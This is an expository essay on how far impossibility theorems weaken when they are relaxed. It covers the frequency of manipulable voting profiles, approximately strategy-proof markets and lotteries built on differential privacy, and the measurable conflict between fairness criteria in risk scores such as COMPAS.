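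The remaining step is to show that the borders meet often. With a neutral rule and four candidates, Isaksson and colleagues take one border between a and b and another between c and d. They connect each edge on the first to each edge on the second by a path that stays on one border or the other. Each path has to switch borders somewhere, and around that point the rule elects at least three candidates, so a manipulable profile is nearby. They then bound how many paths can lead to the same manipulable profile. The number of paths is the product of the sizes of the two borders, which gives the ε² in their theorem.

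Without neutrality, the two large borders may share a candidate, as in the example with a, b and c. Mossel and Rácz group profiles by which voters prefer a to b, and separately by which voters prefer a to c. In one case, voter 1 is decisive between a and b almost throughout certain groups, and voter 2 is decisive between a and c almost throughout others. Preferences on the two pairs are only weakly correlated, so an inequality called reverse hypercontractivity applies. This implies that if an event that depends only on the first pair and an event that depends only on the second each have probability p, both occur with probability at least p³. If voter 1's border instead covers only part of many groups, they look for manipulable profiles around the border's edges.

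### What the bounds are worth

Both papers also prove a simpler bound that contains factorials. The table gives each bound for 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1.

| Rules covered | Probability that a random profile is manipulable is at least | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All (exact theorem alone) | (q!)⁻ⁿ | 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| Neutral, simpler bound | ε²/(2n³q⁶(q!)²) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Neutral, main bound | ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰) | 9 × 10⁻³¹ |
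| All, simpler bound | ε⁵/(4n⁷q¹²(q!)⁴) | 4 × 10⁻³³ |
| All, main bound | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷q¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻²⁸⁸ |

(The simpler bound for all rules measures ε from a slightly larger class, namely rules that depend on one voter or elect at most two candidates.)

The most general theorem gives by far the weakest bound. With four candidates, it improves on the exact theorem only when there are more than 225 voters. The main bound for neutral rules becomes stronger than the simpler one only at 20 candidates. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them, because they aimed to show that the probability is at least polynomial.

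In these papers, a "non-negligible" probability is one that shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the number of voters and candidates. Such a probability can still be tiny, for example 10⁻³⁰. Doubling the electorate from 100 to 200 divides the main lower bound for neutral rules by eight, whereas the lower bound from the exact theorem falls from 10⁻¹³⁸ to 10⁻²⁷⁶.

This defeats the strongest form of the computational defence, in which a voting rule, like a good cipher, would make every feasible attack succeed with a probability that falls faster than every power of n and q. If votes are uniform and the rule stays a fixed distance from the strategy-proof ones, randomly rearranging four adjacent candidates succeeds more often than that. A weaker defence remains possible, because these theorems do not rule out that profitable lies could be hard to find, or absent, in 99.99%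 of elections. Mossel and Rácz therefore conclude only that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations *completely*.

### The frequency for familiar rules

Under plurality, one voter can change the winner only if the top two candidates are tied or one vote apart. With 100 voters and four candidates, random votes produce a tie for first place about 10% of the time and a one-vote lead about 18% of the time. When there is a tie, some supporter of another candidate can almost always gain by switching. When there is a one-vote lead, a switch only creates a tie, which helps about half the time. So about one profile in five is manipulable. Plurality's distance from the nearest dictatorship is about 0.7, and at that distance the main neutral bound guarantees only that at least 4 × 10⁻²⁹ of profiles are manipulable.

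For larger electorates with four candidates, the frequency is about 2/√n, or one profile in 500 for a million voters. Any general lower bound must therefore decline with n, but n⁻⁶⁷ declines far faster than n^(−1/2).

Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, closed this gap for many familiar rules, including plurality, Borda's rule and the single transferable vote. For any fixed number of candidates and uniform votes, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can profitably lie is of order

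$$\min\left\{\frac{B}{\sqrt n},\,1\right\}.$$

With n voters, random fluctuations in the vote totals are of order √n, so a coalition of B voters can overturn the result only if the margin is of order B or less. In an election with 10,000 voters, each extra member adds roughly a constant multiple of 1% to the coalition's chances, until the coalition has about 100 members. The hidden constants may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. For positional rules such as plurality and Borda, electing the candidate in last place is much harder. With q candidates, a large enough coalition's chance of doing this is of order (B/√n)^(q−1), so if B/√n is 0.1 and there are four candidates, it is of order 0.001.

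These rates resolve the complaint about weak exponents for the rules people use, but not for every possible rule. *Election Manipulation*, a survey by Mossel and Rácz, lists finding the correct bounds and identifying the least manipulable reasonable rule as open problems.

### Elections with a favourite

Uniform votes make close elections unusually common. No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution, because if a rule has any profiles without profitable lies, a distribution could produce only those. More realistic distributions can also make manipulation very rare. Suppose 1,000 voters each have a 40% chance of putting a first and a 20% chance for each of b, c and d. Under plurality, the chance that a single voter can profitably lie is then below one in 10¹⁵. Under Xia's theorem, which also covers such cases, the probability falls exponentially with n if the expected vote shares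 are not at or near a tie. However, if an adversary may also alter a fixed fraction of the ballots, and the possible distributions include or average to the uniform one, the probability no longer falls with n.

Coalitions of unlimited size can manipulate votes much more often than single voters can. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, studies a model in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each voting rule has a threshold value of θ. As the number of voters grows, the probability that some coalition can profitably lie tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it.

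For plurality with q candidates, the threshold for θ is (q − 2)/(3q − 2), which is 0.2 when there are four candidates. At that value, the favourite a gets 40% of the first places (20% from the shared ranking and a quarter of the remaining 80%). Half of the voters who choose at random prefer b to a, so a coalition of them can also give b 40%. If θ is larger, the coalition is too small to match a's share.

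| Rule | Threshold for four candidates | Limit for many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Plurality | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Borda | 0.40 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 |

(Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best, and veto elects the one with the fewest last places.)

Instant-runoff voting is the single transferable vote with one winner. Its threshold is zero, so even a slight shared preference protects it once the electorate is large enough. The favourite a then almost certainly has an above-average share of first places among every subset of candidates that includes a. A coalition for b can't reduce this share while b is still in the race, because its members all prefer b to a and so their honest votes weren't going to a. A candidate with an above-average share is never in last place, so a outlasts b. Bartholdi and Orlin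 proved that this rule is computationally hard to manipulate, but its safety in this model doesn't depend on that hardness, because there is usually no profitable lie to find.

Durand tested the model on rankings derived from Netflix ratings and on political elections collected by FairVote. The share of manipulable profiles differed a lot between the two datasets, but with five candidates the thresholds predicted the order of most rules well. The main exceptions were Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules. Under instant-runoff voting, coalitions could manipulate fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles for every number of candidates from three to eleven, so assuming uniform votes can greatly overstate the danger for some rules. Under veto, however, coalitions could manipulate nearly all the profiles in both datasets.

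### Knowing when to lie

A profile counts as manipulable if at least one voter could gain by lying. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan point out that even when random lies succeed with non-negligible probability, perhaps only a small fraction of voters can manipulate efficiently and most can't manipulate at all.

A voter who could gain by lying also has to recognise the opportunity. In the plurality example above, the last voter should abandon c for b only because the other four ballots are split evenly between a and b. If those ballots had put a, b, c and c first, the same lie would have created a tie between b and c, and b would have beaten the voter's favourite. The quantitative theorems measure how often random lies succeed, without subtracting the times they backfire. A program with access to all the ballots can check whether a lie would help before using it, but voters in a secret ballot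 can't check because they don't see how others voted.

A lie is *safe* if it can help the voter and can never hurt them, whatever the unseen ballots contain. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies votes in which each person names a set of items, and an item passes if enough people name it. With 101 voters and a simple majority needed for each item, a voter who knows fewer than 51 of the other ballots has no safe lie. The unseen ballots might leave every item exactly one vote short. The voter's ballot would then decide every item, so an honest ballot would produce exactly the set they want and a lie would not.

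## How much a participant can gain by lying

The theorems on frequency count a profile as manipulable even if the best available lie gains the participant almost nothing. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, limit the size of the gain instead. Suppose each participant's utility, meaning how much they value an outcome, is between 0 and 1. A rule is *ε-strategy-proof* if no participant can raise their expected utility by more than ε by misreporting. People may not bother to lie for a tiny gain, because lying can feel bad and finding a useful lie takes effort.

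If the rule is deterministic, this relaxation achieves nothing. When a lie changes the winner from a to b and the liar prefers b, the liar's utility could be 0 for a and 1 for b, a gain of 1. A deterministic rule that is ε-strategy-proof for any ε below 1 is therefore exactly strategy-proof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. Small gains require uncertainty, either about what other people will report or from a lottery in the rule itself.

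### Markets with many participants

Suppose n identical buyers want to share n/2 tonnes of grain. Each values q tonnes at q − q²/2, so at price p each wants 1 − p tonnes, and the market clears at a price of 1/2. If one buyer understates their demand by s tonnes, the price falls by s/n and that buyer's surplus (value minus payment) becomes

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{n}\right)^2-s^2\right].$$

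The best lie is to understate demand by about 1/(2n), which raises the surplus by a fraction 1/(n² − 1), or about 1% with ten buyers and one part in a million with 1,000. Every buyer can gain by lying, however large the market, so this market gets the worst possible score on a count of manipulable cases, even though the gain soon becomes too small to matter as the number of buyers grows.

A buyer who treats the price as fixed, called a *price-taker*, has no reason to misstate demand, and in a large market everyone is nearly a price-taker. Roberts and Postlewaite proved a general result of this kind in 1976, in what *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* calls the seminal analysis of incentives in large markets. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) describes the result as showing that honesty is approximately optimal whenever prices vary continuously with the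 reports.

A single bidder's lie can also make the price jump. Suppose an auction sells 100 identical items at the highest losing bid. There are 99 bidders who each want one item and bid 10, one who wants two and values each at 10, and one who bids 1. If the bidder who wants two items is honest, the highest losing bid is 10 and they gain nothing. If they ask for only one, the price drops to 1 and they gain 9. The same lie works with a million items, so size alone does not make this auction approximately strategy-proof. However, the bidder must know almost exactly what everyone else will bid.

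Azevedo and Budish therefore average over the other reports, which they assume a participant expects to be drawn independently from some distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. A mechanism (a procedure that turns reports into outcomes) is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every such distribution and every ε > 0, no lie raises a participant's expected payoff by more than ε once there are enough participants. The number required may depend on the distribution. Participants don't need to know the true distribution, because honesty is nearly optimal against all of them.

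A mechanism passes this test if it treats participants alike and no one ever prefers another participant's outcome to their own. A participant who copies someone else's report then gains nothing from receiving that person's outcome. The lie can help only by shifting the overall distribution of reports, and that shift is small compared with the random variation in the other reports. Azevedo and Budish show that the possible gain shrinks roughly like 1/√n. If participants envy only those with better numbers in a tie-breaking lottery, the guaranteed rate is roughly 1/n^(1/4).

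For voting, this test is very easy to pass. Everyone gets the same winner, so nobody can envy anyone else's outcome, and every rule that treats voters alike is strategy-proof in the large. Veto passes, although coalitions could manipulate it at nearly all of Durand's profiles. So do absurd rules, such as one that counts the voters who rank a first, divides the count by three and elects a, b or c according to the remainder. With 100 random voters, somebody can almost always gain by lying under this rule. But a voter who expects the other 99 to vote at random can gain less than 10⁻²³ on average, because all three remainders are almost equally likely whatever that voter does.

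The test also depends on tolerating a small gain from lying. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) requires honesty to be exactly optimal whenever a voter expects the others to draw their votes independently from the same distribution. With at least three candidates, any rule that treats voters alike and satisfies a weak unanimity condition to within ε is then within a constant times ε of a *random dictatorship*. A random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice.

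### Evidence from auctions, schools and hospitals

The test is more informative when people receive different things. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid, so a bidder who values an item at 10 and expects the market to clear at 6 should bid just over 6. Even a price-taker therefore gains by lying. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the clearing price, and a price-taker can safely bid 10. Azevedo and Budish classify other mechanisms in the same way.

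| Problem | Manipulable even in large markets | Strategy-proof in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical items | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one place each | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial |
| Allocating courses | Bidding-points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
| Matching doctors with hospitals | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |

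(In probabilistic serial, participants accumulate probability shares of their favourite remaining option, all at the same speed.)

The studies they collect fit this division. Bidders for government debt shade their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but negligibly in uniform-price ones, even with only 13 bidders. Under the Boston mechanism, schools first admit children who ranked them first, so some parents put a less popular school at the top. Others use their top places on schools their children have little chance of getting into, and sometimes get none of the schools they listed. In the Harvard draft, students misreport their preferences and are worse off overall than if everyone had been honest.

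This evidence is retrospective, and it compares mechanisms that operate in very different settings. Incentives are also not the only cause of lying. Azevedo and Budish cite a survey finding that some doctors misreported their preferences in the US medical match, although honesty is a dominant strategy for them (optimal whatever others do).

Course allocation shows the benefit of relaxing exact strategy-proofness. The only exactly strategy-proof and efficient mechanisms are dictatorships, in which students choose whole schedules one after another. Budish designed an alternative that gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices that roughly balance demand with the available seats. The Wharton business school adopted it in 2013 and told students to treat the prices as given, since each student was only one of 1,600.

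Azevedo and Budish also show how to convert some manipulable mechanisms into ones that are strategy-proof in the large. Participants report their true preferences to a program, which estimates the distribution of preferences from the reports and plays each person's equilibrium strategy for them. The conversion works, and reproduces the old equilibrium outcomes in the limit, if small changes in the estimated distribution have only small effects on outcomes.

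Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm is harder to analyse. Doctors apply to their favourite hospitals, and each hospital provisionally keeps its best applicants. Rejected doctors apply to their next choices until no applications remain. The result is *stable*, which means that no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to what they have. No stable mechanism is strategy-proof for everyone.

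Suppose two hospitals have one post each. Hospital 1 prefers Ana to Ben and hospital 2 prefers Ben to Ana, but Ana prefers hospital 2 and Ben prefers hospital 1. Both doctors get their first choice and both hospitals get their second. Hospital 1 can do better by pretending that Ben is unacceptable. Ben then applies to hospital 2, which drops Ana, and Ana applies to hospital 1.

In a large market, a chain of rejections like this one usually ends at a vacant post before it returns to the hospital that started it. In 2005, Immorlica and Mahdian studied one-to-one matching in which participants on one side list a fixed number of partners, drawn at random. They proved that the share of participants with more than one possible stable partner tends to zero as the market grows, so if everyone else is honest, a given participant also does best by being honest, with high probability. Kojima and Pathak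 (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to employers and schools with several places. Under regularity conditions, the fraction of participants who can gain by lying when others are honest tends to zero, and under a further condition, it is an approximate equilibrium for everyone to be honest. Unlike in the grain market, opportunities to gain by lying in these markets become rare as well as small in expectation.

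### Adding a lottery

A lottery can limit the gain even for a voter who knows every other ballot. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategy-proof voting lottery, meaning one in which no voter can gain by lying, is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A rule is *unilateral* if only one voter can affect the outcome, and *duple* if only two fixed candidates can win. If a strategy-proof lottery also never elects a candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate, it must be a random dictatorship.

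If 520 voters rank a first and 480 rank b first, a random dictatorship elects a with probability 0.52. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (2010), Procaccia looked for the strategy-proof lottery that comes closest to plurality. According to Birrell and Pass, with four candidates the winner under Procaccia's lottery has on average only two thirds as many votes as the plurality winner.

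Allowing a small gain permits much better lotteries. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, borrowed a condition that computer scientists had developed to protect personal data. A mechanism is *ε-differentially private* if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. If P is the distribution of outcomes when a participant is honest and P′ the distribution when they lie, then

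$$\sum_s P'(s)\,u(s) \le e^{\varepsilon}\sum_s P(s)\,u(s).$$

The right-hand sum is the participant's expected utility from reporting honestly, which is at most 1. The gain from lying is therefore at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε = 0.1. This holds for every utility function with values between 0 and 1 and for every set of reports by the other participants.

McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* achieves this for any score that one report can change by at most 1. It elects s with probability

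$$P(s)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon\,\text{score}(s)/2}}{\sum_t e^{\varepsilon\,\text{score}(t)/2}}.$$

Changing one report changes the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. If the score is the number of first places, a has 520, b has 480 and ε = 0.1, then a is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to win as b and wins with probability 0.88.

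Voters can still often gain by lying under this rule. If a voter likes their first and second choices almost equally, and the second has at least as many votes as the first, the voter gains by switching to the second. Nearly every profile contains a voter who could be in this position. But the gain can be small. If the counts are 520 for a, 479 for b and 1 for c, and c's only supporter prefers b to a, switching to b raises b's chance of winning by only about 0.005.

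A larger electorate makes the rule more accurate without weakening this protection. With 100,000 voters, three candidates and ε = 0.1, a bound of McSherry and Talwar guarantees that the winner's vote share is on average at most 0.4 percentage points below the leading candidate's. Protection against coalitions is weaker, because probabilities can change by a factor of e^(tε) when t voters change their ballots together. For ten voters and ε = 0.1, the bound on each member's gain is e − 1, which exceeds 1 and is therefore too large to limit the gain.

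### How small the gain can be

Birrell and Pass use a similar lottery that removes the risk of electing a candidate who is far behind. For each candidate, they count how many ballots would have to change for that candidate to win under the original rule. The probability of electing the candidate falls linearly with this number and reaches zero at some distance δ. For any deterministic rule with k possible winners, this gives an ε-strategy-proof lottery with

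$$\delta \approx \frac{k(k+1)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With three candidates and ε = 0.001, δ is about 12,000 ballots. If 100 million people vote and no change of 12,000 ballots would alter the result, the lottery is certain to elect the correct winner.

No lottery can do much better for plurality. Suppose a leads both rivals by slightly more than 2δ votes and everyone who doesn't vote for a ranks a last. Changing δ ballots cannot make either rival win, so a must win with certainty. If about 4δ supporters of c then switch to b, one at a time, b ends up leading by more than 2δ, and a must have no chance of winning. At least one of these switches must lower a's chance by about 1/(4δ) or more, and a voter who likes b and c equally would gain that much by making it. Therefore ε must be at least about 1/(4δ). With ε = 0.001, any such lottery must sometimes elect a candidate who would need about 250 or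 more changed ballots to win under plurality. If δ is a fixed fraction of the electorate, ε cannot shrink faster than 1/n.

Birrell and Pass make the stronger claim that when ε is below 1/(nk³), the only ε-strategy-proof rules are mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. This is false as stated. A rule that follows one fixed voter's first choice with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise uses plurality, is ε-strategy-proof for every positive ε but is not such a mixture. Their proof considers only voters whose utilities are equally spaced, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be optimal for every utility function. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* studies which rules are possible when honesty must be optimal for only some utility functions. The limit for plurality does not depend on Birrell and Pass's claim, because the switching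 argument proves it directly.

A lottery that limits every voter's gain from lying to a small ε also cannot elect the correct winner with high probability at every profile. This holds if the correct winner is defined by any deterministic rule that can elect at least three candidates and is not a dictatorship. At some profile, a voter can change such a rule's winner from a to b by lying, and prefers b. Suppose the lottery elects the rule's winner with probability at least p at every profile, and the voter's utility is 1 for b and anyone they rank higher, and 0 for everyone else. The voter's expected utility is at most 1 − p if they are honest and at least p if they lie, so 2p − 1 cannot exceed ε. With ε = 0.05, p is at most 52.5%. Birrell and Pass prove a weaker version with a longer proof, and their threshold is 70% for three candidates.

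### Advice that people are free to ignore

Voters have to accept the result of an election, but many mechanisms can only recommend actions. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) studies a program that collects people's preferences and advises each of them privately. In one example, people choose between the beach and the mountains. A mountain lover gets utility 5 if everyone goes to the beach and 10 if everyone goes to the mountains, and the payoffs are reversed for beach lovers. Both outcomes are equilibria, because nobody wants to go alone.

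Suppose the program sends everyone to whichever place the minority prefers. If mountain lovers have a majority of one, it recommends the beach. A single mountain lover can remove that majority by refusing to take part, which sends everyone to the mountains and doubles that person's own payoff. One person's report can change the advice to everybody, even though no individual's trip has much effect on anyone else.

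Ordinary differential privacy would prevent this, but it would make the advice nearly useless, because good advice for one person has to depend on that person's preferences. Kearns and colleagues instead require *joint differential privacy*, under which one person's report can have only a small effect on the advice to everyone else. They add noise to the computation of an approximate equilibrium. If each person's action affects anyone else's payoff by at most 1/n and there are k possible actions, nobody can gain more than about k^(3/4)/n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, by opting out or ignoring the advice. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many people. The result assumes that the program can verify preferences, so people can decline to take part but cannot lie.

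### When honesty gains as little as lying

The bound e^ε − 1 applies to any two reports, not just a lie and the truth, so a participant may gain almost nothing by being honest. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, point out that every strategy is approximately dominant under such a mechanism, and that lying can even be exactly dominant.

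In their example, a seller of a digital product can charge 0.5 or 1. There are 1,000 buyers, who each value the product at 1.2 but could claim to value it at 0.7. The seller uses the exponential mechanism with revenue as the score and ε = 0.1. If everyone is honest, the price is almost certainly 1 and revenue is 1,000. A buyer who claims the lower value raises the probability of the lower price by less than one in a trillion, but this always helps the buyer a little. If all the buyers claim the lower value, the price is almost certainly 0.5 and the seller loses half the revenue. The mechanism is ε-strategy-proof to a good approximation, but its accuracy guarantee assumes honest reports, which buyers have no reason to give.

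Nissim and colleagues fix this with a mechanism that, with a small probability q, ignores the reports and picks a price at random. It then makes each buyer act as if their report were true. At a price of 1, a buyer who claimed a value of 0.7 cannot buy and loses a surplus of 0.2. Each price has probability 1/2, so lying loses the buyer 0.1 on average when the price is random. The gain from lying in the exponential mechanism is less than 2ε, so honesty becomes strictly dominant if 0.1q is at least 2ε.

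This makes telling the truth exactly optimal for each buyer, but the seller's revenue is now only approximately optimal, with a shortfall of order √(ln n/n) per buyer when there are n buyers. In this example, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.065 with a million buyers. With 10,000 buyers it is about 0.5, so the guaranteed revenue is no better than the revenue if everyone lies.

The remedy works only if no individual can change the objective much. It fails for revenue from selling a single item, for example, because one bidder can raise the maximum revenue from 0 to 1. People must also do something after the decision, such as buying or choosing a school, so that the mechanism can hold them to their reports. Voters take no such action after an election. Occasionally electing a random voter's first choice would punish some lies, but each voter has only a 1/n chance of being selected, so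 the punishment can offset only gains of order 1/n. Gibbard's theorem also implies that no added lottery can make honesty exactly optimal for every voter unless the whole rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

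## Fairness requirements that conflict by a measurable amount

Impossibility theorems also limit how fairly a prediction can treat two groups of people. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were roughly correct, and later that year two papers proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable.

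### An identity linking four rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) considers a classifier that labels each person as high or low risk. Four rates describe its performance on a group.

| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of the group who reoffend |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of those labelled high risk who reoffend |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk |
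| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders labelled low risk |

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the classifier correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false ones by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

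If a classifier has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups, each group's false positive rate (FPR) is proportional to the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. The constant of proportionality is (1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV, which is 0.3 when the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3. A group with a base rate of 0.5 then has an FPR of 0.30, and a group with a base rate of 0.3 has an FPR of about 0.13. Groups with different base rates can have equal FPRs only if the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

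In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova reports false positive rates of 45% and 23%, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. These figures imply positive predictive values of about 62% and 59%, so defendants labeled high-risk were nearly equally likely to reoffend in both groups. But if a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

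### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores between 0 and 1. They call people who have the outcome being predicted *positives* and everyone else *negatives*. *Calibration within groups* requires that, in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v are positives. The two *balance* conditions require the average score of positives to be the same in both groups, and likewise for negatives.

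Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)x+py=p, \quad\text{or}\quad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, both groups can satisfy this equation only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but does not distinguish between people.

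Calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive values (PPVs), although Chouldechova treats equal PPVs as a consequence of calibration. PPVs can differ because one group may have a larger proportion of very high scores among its members above the cutoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, where a common cutoff of 0.5 produces PPVs of 73.1% and 68.5%.

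### Loosening the requirements

Suppose again that the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The PPVs average 0.7 across the two groups and the FNRs average 0.3, but the group with the higher base rate may have a higher PPV, a higher FNR, or both. The table shows the remaining gap in false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Difference allowed | In FNR only | In PPV only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
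| 5 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| 7.5 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

Relaxing the PPV requirement narrows the gap in false positive rates much more than relaxing the FNR requirement. If all three rates may differ between the groups by the same amount, about 7.5 points is enough to make the requirements compatible. The gap is smaller for a better classifier. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates are 10% and 4.3%. Closer base rates also narrow the gap, from the original 17.1 points to 5.5 when the base rates are 0.5 and 0.45.

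For scores, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly equal base rates and nearly perfect prediction are the only ways to come close to meeting all three conditions. Suppose that calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\;3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right).$$

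Since f(ε) goes to zero with ε, the impossibility still holds for any fixed pair of unequal base rates and any fixed amount of prediction error once ε is small enough. But f shrinks slowly. It is about 0.105 when ε is 1% and 0.32 when ε is 5%, so with a 5% tolerance the theorem does not rule out any two base rates within 32 points of each other.

A bound by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, is proportional to the tolerances and often much more restrictive. Suppose a score is exactly calibrated, and the average scores of positives and of negatives each differ between the groups by at most ε. Their argument then gives, in each group,

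$$y-x\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{|p_a-p_b|},$$

where p_a and p_b are the two base rates. For a calibrated score, y − x is the share of the variance in outcomes that the score explains, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.05, the score must explain at least 75% of the variance.

Matsui Smola and Smola report a base-rate gap of 0.132 between Black and white defendants in their version of the COMPAS data. At the same tolerance, a calibrated score would have to explain at least 62% of the variance in reoffending. By Chouldechova's figures, COMPAS's high- and low-risk labels explain less than 10% of that variance in either group.

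The trade-off is especially simple if a calibrated score explains the same share R of the variance in outcomes in both groups. The average scores of the two groups then differ by exactly (1 − R)|p_a − p_b|, where p_a and p_b are the base rates, both among positives and among negatives. If R is 0.1 and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, both gaps are 0.18. Halving them requires raising R to 0.55.

### Fair selections in real data

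In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness on several criteria is "much more possible than was previously believed". They argue that people who use classifiers rarely need exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points.

They first counted the combinations of base rates, FPRs, FNRs and PPVs that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups, using steps of one percentage point. When the three performance rates had to match exactly, there were 3,640 combinations, and all of them had equal base rates. When each performance rate could differ by up to 10 points, there were 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations for base rates less than 20 points apart. All these combinations are arithmetically possible, but a real classifier may be unable to achieve many of them.

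Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for the case where accuracy replaces PPV, but these requirements do not conflict. A classifier with an FPR and an FNR of 20% in both groups is 80% accurate in both, whatever their base rates.

They then used five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' results, Taiwanese loan defaults, diabetes in Bangladesh, and a large US population survey. These gave 16 outcomes and 32 comparisons between groups defined by characteristics such as sex, race or education. For each comparison, they used an optimisation program to search for a list of people on which each group's FPR, FNR and PPV were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They capped the overall PPV at 70% and looked for lists that met the fairness conditions without lowering it further.

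The program found suitable lists in 29 of the 32 comparisons, including 15 where it found them for every list size tested. The table includes all three failures.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked (% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| US income, by sex | 36%, 47% | All |
| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban | 40%, 28% | 5–90 |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90%, 45% | 5–10 |
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4%, 11% | None |
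| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Taiwanese loan default, by education | 25%, 11%, 22% | None |

Bell and colleagues observe that fair lists are easier to find when base rates are close to 50%. The identity explains why, since it depends on the ratio of the odds. Base rates of 36% and 47% are farther apart than base rates of 4% and 11%, but their odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 2.7 for the second pair. In the other two failures, the largest factors are 2.9 and 3.9.

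### Why the two results are compatible

The approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues rules out little at these tolerances. Only the diabetes comparison, out of 32, has a base-rate gap above 32 points, so at a 5% tolerance the theorem would allow all the others even if Bell and colleagues had required full calibration.

Equal PPV is a weaker requirement than calibration. PPV concerns only people labelled high risk, whereas calibration also constrains the *false omission rate*, the share of people labelled low risk who turn out to be positives. In the example where FNR, PPV and FPR each differ by 7.5 points between the groups, the false omission rates are 31% and 12%. A low-risk label is therefore much less reliable in one group than in the other, even though the classifier nearly meets the other three criteria.

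*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes an attempt to control this rate as well. Often no classifier was feasible at a tolerance of 0.05, so the experiment used 0.10 and dropped two other criteria, equal selection rates and equal FPRs.

Bell and colleagues' program also had everyone's true outcome when it chose the lists. It could have predicted perfectly, but the cap on PPV forced it to include some errors, which it could distribute between the groups to meet the fairness requirements. A real classifier has only the data available before the outcome, which may not be enough to identify which people to swap. The experiment therefore shows that fair lists exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that produces one.

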